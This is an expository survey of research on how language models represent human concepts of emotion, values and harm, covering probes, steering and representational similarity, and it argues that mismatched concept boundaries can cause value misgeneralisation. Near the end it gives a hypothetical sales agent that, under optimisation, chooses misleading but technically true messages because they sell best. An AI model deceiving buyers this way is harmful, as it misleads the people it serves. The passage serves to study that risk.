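A model can pick plausible labels without reproducing people's doubts about them. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, studied 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with emotions such as amusement or annoyance. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models labelled every comment 40 times. The researchers measured the spread of labels by entropy, the sum in Wright's formula before taking the exponential. Entropy is zero when all the labels are the same and rises as they become more varied.

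The entropy of the models' answers correlated with the entropy of people's answers at only 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on labelled comments from the same collection, reached 0.47. The measure of human entropy is crude because so few people labelled each comment. Three people who each choose one label can only all agree, split two to one, or all differ. That limits the possible correlation, but it doesn't explain why RoBERTa did about twice as well on the same comments.

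The models differed substantially from people even on comments where all the annotators had chosen the same emotion, while RoBERTa came much closer. Models matched people best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that readers must infer from context, such as approval.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models recognize the values a text expresses. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which he arranged in a circle so that neighbours, such as tradition and conformity, express compatible motives. Twenty models read 1,000 short Russian texts and ranked the three most fitting values for each. Their first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among the three 89.2% of the time. About half of the errors confused the right value with a neighbour,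 roughly twice the share expected from the models' general preferences for some labels alone.

Several confusions ran mostly in one direction. Models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism (concern for all people and nature) as benevolence (concern for those close to us), but made the opposite mistake on only 2.9% of the benevolence texts. Chetvergov and colleagues warn that a model with this tendency could recast a demand for equal access as a matter of charity. In the garden example, it might treat Cleo's claim that she is owed a share based on her need as a request for kindness.

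"Right" here means only matching a reference label chosen by two other models, and the study kept only texts on which those two agreed. Two human annotators then labelled every text and agreed on 62.4%. Their individual labels matched the reference 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the best model, Gemma-4-26B. Human disagreement with the labels doesn't explain most of the models' errors, because the models' accuracy rose only to 70.6% on the 611 texts where both annotators confirmed the reference label. The annotators had definitions and examples of the ten values, whereas the models saw only the values' names, so some of the one-way confusions may come from misunderstanding Schwartz's terms.

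### Settling on a meaning

An assistant often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. Someone who asks it to divide $180 among three people wants three amounts rather than a lecture on theories of justice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this and object only when the choice does further harm, such as when the assistant presents a value judgment as a neutral fact. An assistant could avoid that by proposing $100, $60 and $20, saying that it divided the money by hours, and adding that equal shares would be $60 each. If the user has already said that the three agreed to an hourly rate, the assistant wouldn't need to add this explanation.

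To mention the right alternatives, the assistant needs information about which ones people hold. So far, prompting has done little to reproduce this range of views. Inoshita's team raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. This brought all four models' answers closer to the human distribution, but GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21 because the added variation wasn't concentrated on the comments that divided people. Assigning characters to models has also had weak or inconsistent effects. Han's team found that generous and selfish characters changed only some judgments, and when Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o to care about inequality, it minimized inequality in only about 17% of its answers. Telling models what share of people had chosen each division did change the answers they gave most often, but this requires surveying people first.

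Training has helped where there was plenty of suitable data. RoBERTa learned from a collection of 58,000 comments that kept each annotator's answer. Statistical corrections fitted to human labels reduced the distance between the other models' answers and the human distribution by up to 14%, but RoBERTa remained much closer. Han's team had only 1,500 human judgments to train Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B. Phi-4 improved on some questions by giving people's most common answer, but it did not learn to tell fair divisions from unfair ones. Gemma's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%.

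Part of Phi-4's collapse onto the common answer may come from how the researchers read its output. If 60% of people accept a share, the usual training penalty is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

where q is the probability the model gives to "yes". The penalty is lowest at q = 0.6, so training does reward the human spread. But Han's team ran its open models at temperature 0, where a model always prints its likelier answer, and a model with exactly the right probability would still say yes every time. Comparing the probabilities themselves with people's answers would show whether the spread had been lost in training or only in the output.

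Even a neural network that perfectly matched the spread of human answers would reproduce some noise. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that when researchers ask people who should receive a donated kidney, people disagree with each other, and each person's own answers are unstable.

Another approach is to use a model's inconsistency to find the cases that need human judgment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system, presented by Dave Willner, that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. This works only if the model gives consistent verdicts on clear cases. If Purushothama's team had required the same verdict under all nine wordings, 2,061 of their 2,070 combinations would have gone to a person.

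## Comparing the internal representations of moral concepts

Rewording a question changed many models' verdicts on the insurance disputes, so answers can be an unreliable guide to the concept behind them. Some researchers study activations instead. They either compare the distances between the activations for different cases or search for a direction that corresponds to a concept such as care. Both methods have found structure that partly resembles people's, but the boundary can differ even when the structure matches.

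### Four acts on a line

Representational similarity analysis compares how two systems represent the same list of cases. A researcher measures the distance between every pair of cases in each system, then ranks each system's distances from smallest to largest. The score is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Because the method uses only distances within each system, it can compare people's ratings on a seven-point scale with activations that contain thousands of numbers.

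Suppose a person places four acts on a line by how harmful they seem. Eating a flatmate's last biscuit is at 1, reading her postcard at 2, reading her diary at 4 and publishing the diary at 8. Model A puts the acts at the same points. Model B differs only on reading the diary, which it puts at 6.

| Pair of acts | Distance for the person and model A | Rank | Distance for model B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
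| Biscuit, postcard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Postcard, diary | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Biscuit, diary | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Diary, publication | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Postcard, publication | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Biscuit, publication | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

When no distances tie, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of pairs and D is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Model A's ranks are the same as the person's, so it scores a perfect 1. Model B's squared differences add up to 6, which gives 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83.

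Suppose the person classifies an act as harmful if it is above 3, while model A's cut-off is 5. They classify reading the diary differently, even though model A's score is perfect. If model B's cut-off is 3, it classifies all four acts as the person does, despite its lower score. A model that reversed the line, with the biscuit at −1 and publication at −8, would also score 1, because reversing the line doesn't change the distances between acts.

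### Easy distinctions and hard ones

A high similarity score can come mostly from a single coarse distinction. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) studied posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 about mental health and 11 about other subjects, such as jokes and personal finance. They used two models to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and averaged the embeddings for each community. They then compared the distances between these averages with distances based on an expert-informed table of each community's symptoms.

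The smaller model scored 0.70 across all 28 communities, but a table that recorded only which communities concerned mental health correlated with the symptom table at 0.71. Within the 17 mental-health communities, where that distinction can't help, the model scored 0.54. Shared subject matter also explained part of the match. When the researchers controlled for the topics people wrote about, the score across all the communities fell to 0.42.

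Zhu and colleagues warn that two systems can have a similar overall structure and still differ around category boundaries. They therefore calculate a margin for each post:

margin = distance to the nearest other category's average − distance to its own category's average

A negative margin means that the post is closer to another category than to its own. If a model shares the experts' structure, these misplaced posts should fall mostly between communities with similar symptoms. The study's score for this pattern rose from 0.237 to 0.521 after training, but only in a simulation with six invented categories. Researchers have yet to apply this useful measure to moral cases.

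How closely a model matches people can also depend on whether ratings or similarities are compared. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm and slang, on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the students' at 0.74, but its distances between sentences correlated with theirs at 0.63. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.68 and 0.49. Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern, with 0.31 for ratings and 0.49 for distances, but a stricter prompt lowered the correlation for distances to 0.19.

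Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from different underlying representations. However, they calculated distances from each sentence's 40 ratings, not from activations, so the study compares two summaries of the models' answers. The ratings were averaged over a whole category of sentences, which removes noise, while the distances used single sentences. Some of the gap would therefore probably have appeared even if GPT-4 had organized the sentences exactly as the students did.

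### Probes, averages and pushes

A linear probe reads a concept directly from activations. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

score = w·h + b

A positive score means the concept applies. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the weights w are (2, 1) and b is −5. A case at (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 − 5 = 2, so the probe accepts it. A case at (1, 1) scores −2, so the probe rejects it. The weights give the direction in which the concept increases, and b sets the cut-off. If b were −8, the direction would be the same, but the probe would reject both cases.

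If a probe works on cases outside its training data, the activations must contain information that separates the two groups. But the network may not use that information when it answers. The probe may also have learned something that accompanies the concept, like the image classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them.

To find a direction without training a classifier, a researcher can subtract one group's average activation from another's, as Zhao's team did for harmful and harmless requests. If stories about cruelty average (4, 2) and other stories average (1, 2), the difference is (3, 0). Dividing by its length gives the direction v = (1, 0), and a new case with activation h gets the score v·h. This method picks up every average difference between the groups, including differences in story length or tone, and it doesn't supply a cut-off score.

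Steering, which Zhao's team also used, tests whether a direction can affect behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

If increasing α steadily changes the answers in the expected way, and random directions of the same length do not, the direction can influence the model's output. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction than a successful probe would be. But a large α can put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, so the model may not normally rely on that direction.

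In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a single moral direction in a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences. They put verbs such as *steal*, *lie*, *love* and *help* into questions like "Should I lie?" and took the direction along which the resulting activations varied most. Scores on this direction correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. Using randomly chosen verbs instead gave a moderate correlation at best.

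The direction's scores reflected some changes of meaning. On a scale from −1 to 1, killing people scored −1.0 and killing time scored 0.4. But eating meat scored −0.6, the same as stealing. The students were evenly divided about this (0.0), and the people online mostly approved of it (0.8). Helping old people scored only 0.1, while the two groups gave it 0.8 and 0.9.

### Five foundations or one kind of harm

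More recent studies look for several moral directions. Most of them use Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed. It describes five recurring moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Laughing at an injured child violates care, cheating at cards violates fairness, and spitting on a grave violates sanctity. A later version adds liberty. Its developers call care and fairness individualizing, because they protect individuals, and call loyalty, authority and sanctity binding, because they hold groups together.

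Moral Foundations Theory conflicts with the template theory of harm, which holds that people condemn all moral violations largely because they perceive a victim. Brain recordings give some support to the idea of separate foundations. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues had 64 people judge short stories. Brain areas involved in thinking about other people's minds were more active for moral violations than for breaches of convention, and each foundation also had a distinguishable pattern of activity.

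Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) applied representational similarity analysis to brain activity during stories about harm and purity. They pointed out that they couldn't directly see how the brain would organize an unsorted set, because they had sorted the stories into these domains in advance. The same limit applies when researchers give a language model stories already sorted by moral foundation.

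Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, searched for the five foundations in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each before and after post-training. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The team used GPT-5-mini to expand a standard set of vignettes to about 200 for each foundation, plus a similar number about breaches of social convention. Human experts reviewed the additions. For each foundation, the team subtracted the average activation for the conventional breaches from the average for the foundation's vignettes.

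They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They scored each post by multiplying its activation by the direction, and measured the gap between the scores of posts about a foundation and those of non-moral posts, in units of the spread within each group. Before post-training, all 35 combinations of model and foundation had a gap, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median gap, at 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, at 0.24.

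Yu and colleagues describe these results as significant separability and report that every AUC was above 0.55, but the weakest results are close to chance. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the groups misclassifies about 47% of posts at a separation of 0.16 and about 36% at 0.71. These results also come from the layer that worked best for each model and foundation.

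The posts were also easier than typical ones, because the researchers kept only those with a single label that annotators had given with high confidence. This is a sensible way to check whether a direction exists, but it removes the posts on which annotators hesitated, where a boundary would be easiest to study.

### What post-training and steering changed

The directions already separated posts before post-training, so the models must have learned something about the foundations from predicting text. Post-training changed the separation differently in each family. For Llama-3.1-8B, the separation for care rose by 0.35, while for Qwen2.5-7B all five separations fell, by 0.09 to 0.34. Post-training also made the directions in Llama more consistent. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the share of layers in which posts about a foundation scored lower than non-moral posts fell from 33% to 4%.

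In the steering experiments, the team pushed activations along each direction and had the models answer a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed almost in proportion to the size of the push. The effects were modest. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, a push one tenth as long as a typical activation moved the score by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.04 before post-training. Steering also shifted the models' answers about political views and Schwartz's basic values. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared internal structure, but it also means that a push meant for one foundation affects more than that foundation.

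A further analysis divided the directions into finer features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few components chosen from a very large set. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, some features for care responded to descriptions of physical suffering and others to emotional distress. These resemble two of the meanings that make *harmful* ambiguous. A model could therefore represent the two kinds of harm separately and still combine them in a one-word verdict.

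### Directions that share a part

A different method gave similar but not identical results. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, including liberty, on three OLMo models that had not had post-training. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 sentences about its foundation from 32 neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic, and then classified 16 new sentences. Every probe in the main model classified all 16 correctly in at least one layer, though with so few sentences the true accuracy could be as low as 79%.

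The study's main measure is the cosine between two probes' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine for the six moral foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Probes for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, averaged 0.013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but partly aligned.

They may have something other than morality in common. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he did not run the control that would separate morality from emotion. Sharing comparison sentences can also make directions more similar. When he compared six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of giving each its own matched set, their average cosine rose to 0.53. Yu's team used one shared set of conventional breaches for all five foundations, so some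 of the similarity between their directions could come from that set.

A more serious doubt comes from directions that the study estimated from 30 published vignettes, five for each foundation. Each had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the direction for the same foundation in the original sentences. Reblitz-Richardson regards this as support because all six cosines were positive and five vignettes give a noisy estimate. But the cosines are lower than the average of 0.26 between different foundations within the original set. If a direction represents care in particular, it should match the care direction from the other set better than the loyalty direction from that set.

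### No sign of the two groups

If the models followed Moral Foundations Theory, directions within the same group (individualizing or binding) should be more similar than directions from different groups. In the middle layer for which the study reports all 15 cosine similarities, the averages are almost the same, at about 0.265 within groups and 0.26 between them.

Reblitz-Richardson tested this by comparing the theory's grouping with the other nine ways of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the theory's grouping had fitted best, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 10, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The observed probabilities were 0.40 or higher in the main model. The test can't rule out a small grouping effect, but a large one is unlikely, since the theory's grouping never ranked higher than fourth out of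 ten.

Yu and colleagues also failed to find the two groups. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of their 14 models, and sanctity was far from everything else in 12. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14. The two studies disagree about sanctity, which most often paired with care in the OLMo models. A clustering program given no labels recovered almost none of the foundations from the activations of the largest OLMo model. Its groupings scored 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. This bears on Wasserman's warning, because the same foundations were easy to find when labels were used.

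Yu's team concludes that its results favour several moral dimensions over a single dimension of harm. The separations of 0.16 to 0.71 between moral and non-moral posts can't establish that, because one general direction for moral content could produce them for all five foundations. The distances between foundations are better evidence. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart, which is hard to explain with a single dimension. But loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart, so the models seem to have about three clusters (care, sanctity, and the other three together) instead of five separate foundations.

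Reblitz-Richardson makes a weaker claim. He rejects the idea of a single detector of moral content because the cosines are far below 1, but he also finds a shared component, which fully independent moral foundations would not have. His results are compatible with a general representation of something as morally loaded, combined with content specific to each foundation.

Neither study refutes the template theory. A model can represent grave-spitting and line-cutting differently because one story is about the dead and the other about shops, and still rate each act as wrong to the extent that it represents a victim. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure how strongly victimless offences against sanctity activate the direction for care, and whether that activation predicts how wrong the model rates them. They could then steer the model along that direction and check whether it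 rates those offences as more wrong.

These directions also reflect a text's topic more than its moral verdict. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not right acts from wrong ones. A network could represent that a story concerns care without separating a kind act from a cruel one. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested 23 models for that distinction and found that they often failed to separate opposed moral categories, or to preserve differences in typicality within one. They also conclude that training a model to give the right answers leaves its moral categories unchanged. This claim is stronger than Yu's results suggest, since post-training did change the separations in that study, though not in a consistent direction.

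### Models, brains and wrongness ratings

The studies of directions compare models with labels that people assigned. *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025) used a wider range of human data, comparing activations from several mid-sized models with the structure of Moral Foundations Theory, with brain activity and with ratings of how wrong acts were. The foundations were easiest to read from the models' middle layers, which also matched activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the middle of the brain, and predicted the wrongness ratings.

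Karami and colleagues report a hierarchy consistent with Moral Foundations Theory, but the two 2026 studies found no trace of the theory's main division. The methods differ enough that both results could be right. Distances between whole stories can reflect subject and emotional tone, which Reblitz-Richardson's matched sentences partly control for. Karami and colleagues interpret the agreement between models, brains and ratings as evidence of a shared basis for moral evaluation, but the three could also agree because they all respond to some simpler property of the stories, such as how upsetting they are.

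A good overall match with the brain can hide specific differences. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded brain activity from a storyteller and 22 listeners. Twenty other people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, such as space, emotion and causality. Both sets of ratings helped predict how the listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's, and larger models came closer to people.

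The biggest differences between people and models concerned animacy, emotion and socialness. If those differences extend to whole stories, they would matter for the concept of harm, because people's judgments of harm depend on who has a mind and who is suffering. But Hong and colleagues used ratings of isolated Mandarin words and did not ask for moral judgments. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap, since larger models tended to be closer to people.

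### Finding the cut-off

One of Reblitz-Richardson's tests does concern cut-offs. He applied the probes he had trained on short statements to stories about dilemmas, such as one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. The probes for care and fairness still worked well, but those for authority and loyalty did little better than guessing, even in a larger model.

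He found that the directions still separated moral stories from neutral ones. For every foundation, the moral story scored higher than its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of pairs. But the change from statements to stories had shifted the scores, so the old cut-off no longer fell between the two kinds of text. Suppose neutral statements score 1 and moral ones 3, with the cut-off at 2. If neutral stories score 3 and moral ones 5, the moral stories still score higher, but the probe labels every story as moral because both scores are above 2.

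The probe set that cut-off, and the model's later layers may adjust for the difference between statements and stories. Still, researchers can't assume that a cut-off found on simple sentences marks the same boundary in longer cases. The foundations also explained little of how the models represented dilemmas. On average, the two foundations in conflict accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for two unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest may reflect storytelling style.

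Researchers could look for a model's own cut-off with graded series of cases, like the rising offers to Hank for damaging his neighbour's property. In one series, someone could read a line of a flatmate's diary, then a page, then all of it. Another could vary how cruel a joke is. For each case, the researchers would record the model's verdict and the case's score on a direction for harm in the model's representations. If the verdict changed at about the same score in every series, that score would be a good candidate for what the model bases its verdicts on. If it changed at widely different scores, some other feature would have to be involved.

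Steering could then measure how far each case is from the model's boundary. If reading the diary is at 4 and the model's cut-off is 5, a push of just over 1 should make the model call it harmful, while reading the postcard, at 2, should need a push of just over 3. Random pushes of the same size should have no such effect. If the model shares people's boundary, the cases that divide people evenly should need the smallest pushes, so a large push for one of these cases would show that the model's boundary lies somewhere else.

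## Why mismatched concepts could produce mismatched values

A model could draw the boundary of harm in a different place from people and never do anything they object to, if the cases between the two boundaries never came up. The argument that such a difference is dangerous has four premises:

1. People state their values, and machines learn them, through concepts.
2. Training cases come mostly from a concept's centre.
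3. Many boundaries fit those cases.
4. Deployment and optimisation push a system towards the edge.

If all four hold, a system can behave as intended on cases similar to those it was trained on but pursue something else on unfamiliar ones. Researchers call this value misgeneralisation.

### Equal shares of juice

How someone follows an instruction to share juice equally depends on what they count as equal. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues note that young children think a tall glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who both want equal shares could therefore disagree about whether the two glasses are equal.

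A system that copied people's actions exactly might not need concepts, but it would have no basis for acting in a situation nobody had demonstrated. To apply what it has learned to new situations, a system must treat some differences between cases as important and ignore others, which amounts to having a concept, even if no word exists for it.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied the problem with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a person's goals from behaviour. The observer considers possible reward functions R, which say how much the person values each outcome, and asks how well each explains the observed actions ζ:

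P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

A goal inferred in one situation can help predict behavior in others. Someone who learns from meals at home that a friend dislikes spinach can predict that she will avoid it in a restaurant. But to calculate P(ζ | R), the probability that a person with goal R would take the actions ζ, the standard method assumes that the person knows how her surroundings work and plans almost perfectly.

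In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked. She goes to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she likes the restaurant better.

The proposed remedy is to infer Alice's understanding of the situation together with her goals:

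P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

Here T̃ describes what Alice thinks her actions will lead to. Suppose the observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either place, and that people who can reach both choose their favourite 95% of the time. On two trips the bakery is in the courtyard, and Alice buys fast food. On a third, in another town, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. An observer who assumes she knew about the building puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at only 5%. If the observer allows a 60% chance that she didn't know, in which case she had to buy fast food, the probability rises to 92%. Even a 10% chance would raise it to 68%.

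Rane and colleagues simulated this in three small mazes containing blocks with passable squares. Some of the simulated people treated those squares as walls. In the hardest scenario, the person preferred a pink goal but could reach it without using those squares in only one maze. The standard method confidently inferred that she preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method got her preference right.

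They also give an upper bound on how much worse a system could do by ignoring the person's understanding:

gap ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

|R|max is the largest reward, each step's reward counts γ times as much as the step before, and the mismatch is the largest difference between how the maze works and how the person thinks it works. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 110 times larger. But the bound is too loose to reveal much about the mazes. If moves always succeed, mistaking a passable square for a wall gives a mismatch of 2, so with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.9 the bound is 180. Under those conditions no two plans can differ by more than 20. The simulation is therefore better evidence than the bound.

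In an experiment, 100 people watched the same routes and judged whether each traveller knew about the passable squares and which goal she preferred. In three scenarios, 98% or 99% inferred the right preference, and in the hardest one 70% did. Across the four scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's, but four points are too few to establish that one correlation is higher than the other. The result from the hardest scenario is more informative, because the standard method confidently gave the wrong answer there. However, the instructions had told participants that some travellers might overlook the passable squares, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have thought of this themselves.

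Alice lacks a fact about a door, whereas someone with a mismatched concept draws its boundary in an unusual place. A value-laden concept could lead to the same mistaken inference, though the paper doesn't test one. Suppose the manager of a care home reads residents' postcards aloud to them but forbids staff to open their letters. An assistant that counts all post as private would infer that she cares little about privacy. But she may care about it a great deal and count only sealed post as private. Joint inference could discover this only if its designer had included her concept among the possibilities. Rane's team could include the relevant concepts because they built the mazes and knew which features mattered, but they acknowledge that real settings have countless more features.

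### Cases that nobody has labelled

The second premise, that training cases come from the centre, fits the datasets researchers build to test concepts. Many of these, like Yu's Reddit posts, leave out cases where annotators hesitated. The premise fits pretraining less well. People write about cases because they are disputed, so court reports and advice columns probably contain more than their share of borderline ones. A language model may have processed more arguments about doubtful consent than any person will ever read. Developers can also add hard cases during post-training.

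No dataset can include cases that don't exist yet. *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on teaching values to machines by example, uses the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage. People had no ready answer to whether withdrawing her life support would be murder, and had to argue it out. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine the answer, because nobody then had to consider such a case. To match people's judgments, a machine would have to extend the concept as they do, using moral considerations that had played no part in labelling the old cases.

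### Tanks on cloudy days

If cases differ in n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ cases. Each can fall inside or outside a concept's boundary, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible boundaries. Four features give 16 cases and 65,536 boundaries. Labelling ten cases leaves 2⁶ = 64 boundaries that fit every label, and any unlabelled case falls inside half of them and outside the other half. Real cases have far more features, so there are too many to label them all, and labels alone can't single out one boundary.

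Yudkowsky was replying to Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that more powerful machines should then take this as their basic value. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would not miss a difference so obvious to people. But photographs labelled as smiles or not smiles fit both a concept that includes the microscopic faces and one that excludes them. According to Yudkowsky, the right answer seems obvious to Hibbard because he is using his own values as well as the photographs.

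Testing a network on new examples doesn't reveal that it learned the wrong concept if they share the accidental features of the old ones. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he warns may not be true, about a network meant to find camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The network learned from 100 photographs and then sorted another 100 perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

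Counting the possible boundaries isn't enough to predict which one a system will learn, because a learner doesn't choose among them at random. Yudkowsky accepts this and says the outcome depends on how the system generalises. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, which may explain why they generalise well despite the enormous number of alternatives. The number of possible boundaries is therefore a concern only if the human one is not among the simple ones. For the network in the story, weather was simpler to learn than tanks. A language model has already had to predict how people use the word *harm*, so the human concept may be one of the simplest for it to learn.

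### Twenty messages in a thousand

Suppose an agent writes sales messages for used cars and classifies 1,000 possible messages as honest. It is wrong about 20 of them, which mislead the buyer without stating anything false. Each of those 20 would sell more cars than any of the other 980. The agent would mislead the buyer 2% of the time if it picked from the 1,000 at random, but every time if it picked the message that sells best, even though its concept of honesty is the same in both cases.

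Weaker optimisation gives results in between. If the agent draws ten messages at random, allowing repeats, and sends the one that sells best, the probability that it misleads the buyer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With a hundred draws, the probability is 87%.

All this depends on the misleading messages selling best. If sales were unrelated to honesty, the maximiser would also go wrong only 2% of the time. But people often forbid an act because someone would otherwise gain from it, and sellers profit from deception. So when a system wrongly permits such an act, it is likely to rank high among the system's options. A mistake about a rule that nobody gains by breaking would matter much less.

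Alexander (2018) describes a milder effect in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*. Grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, yet the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arm. If the correlation is 0.9, the strongest grip among 10,000 people will typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and that person's arm strength about 3.5. Someone who looked for the strongest arm by testing grips would therefore usually find one nearly as strong.

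Happiness is similar, in Alexander's view, because it combines life satisfaction, positive emotion and a sense of meaning. Two people who learned the word from the same clear examples might agree on nearly every comparison and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier. Moral systems agree about giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, but they diverge further than this in extreme cases, where what one recommends may be abominable by another's standards. So even if an optimiser agrees with people on ordinary cases, the option it ranks highest could be nearly as good as the one people rank highest, or it could be terrible.

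Optimisation can expose hidden differences between image classifiers' concepts and people's. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that classifiers agree with people on ordinary photographs, but that a change people barely notice can make one classify an apple as a toaster. Better training can reduce the problem. When Fort and colleagues required classifiers to give the same answer at several resolutions, the changes needed to fool them became ones that people could understand, such as adding green skin and spikes to turn an elephant into a dinosaur.

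The kind of search matters too. A face generator's most typical output is an ordinary face, whereas maximising a classifier's score for *face* can produce something strange. Similarly, a sales agent that looked for a typical honest message would be safer than one that looked for the most profitable message it could class as honest.

### Do different learners find the same concepts?

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that a concept has many plausible boundaries. The hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away. For example, we can predict a gas's effects on its surroundings from its temperature, pressure and volume, without knowing the position of each molecule. If so, many kinds of learner should arrive at the same summaries, and these should match ordinary human concepts.

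Wentworth adds, in reply to a comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so no two are arbitrarily close to each other. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. If *harm* were a natural abstraction, a system whose concept of harm was close enough to the human one would have exactly the human concept.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent's concept must translate into another's. Suppose Dana and Raj make the same predictions about two observations, and each explains the connection between the observations with a hidden quantity. Raj's quantity is certain to determine Dana's, whatever quantity he uses, if and only if hers meets two conditions. Once she knows it, neither observation helps her predict the other (mediation), and she can work it out from either observation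 alone (redundancy). Redundancy is necessary because Raj might use one of the observations as his quantity. Temperature meets both conditions for distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, because it can be worked out from either part and nothing else about one part helps to predict the other.

Some sets of observations have no such quantity, and others have one only approximately. In the approximate case, the theorem limits the average uncertainty, which can be small even when there is a large mismatch at the boundary. Suppose Dana hears two accounts of each incident. Either account alone settles whether there was consent in 90% of incidents and leaves the other 10% a coin toss. A coin toss is one bit of uncertainty, so the average is only 0.1 bits and her concept nearly meets the redundancy condition. Raj's concept could then determine her verdict in every clear incident and leave it a coin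 toss in every borderline one.

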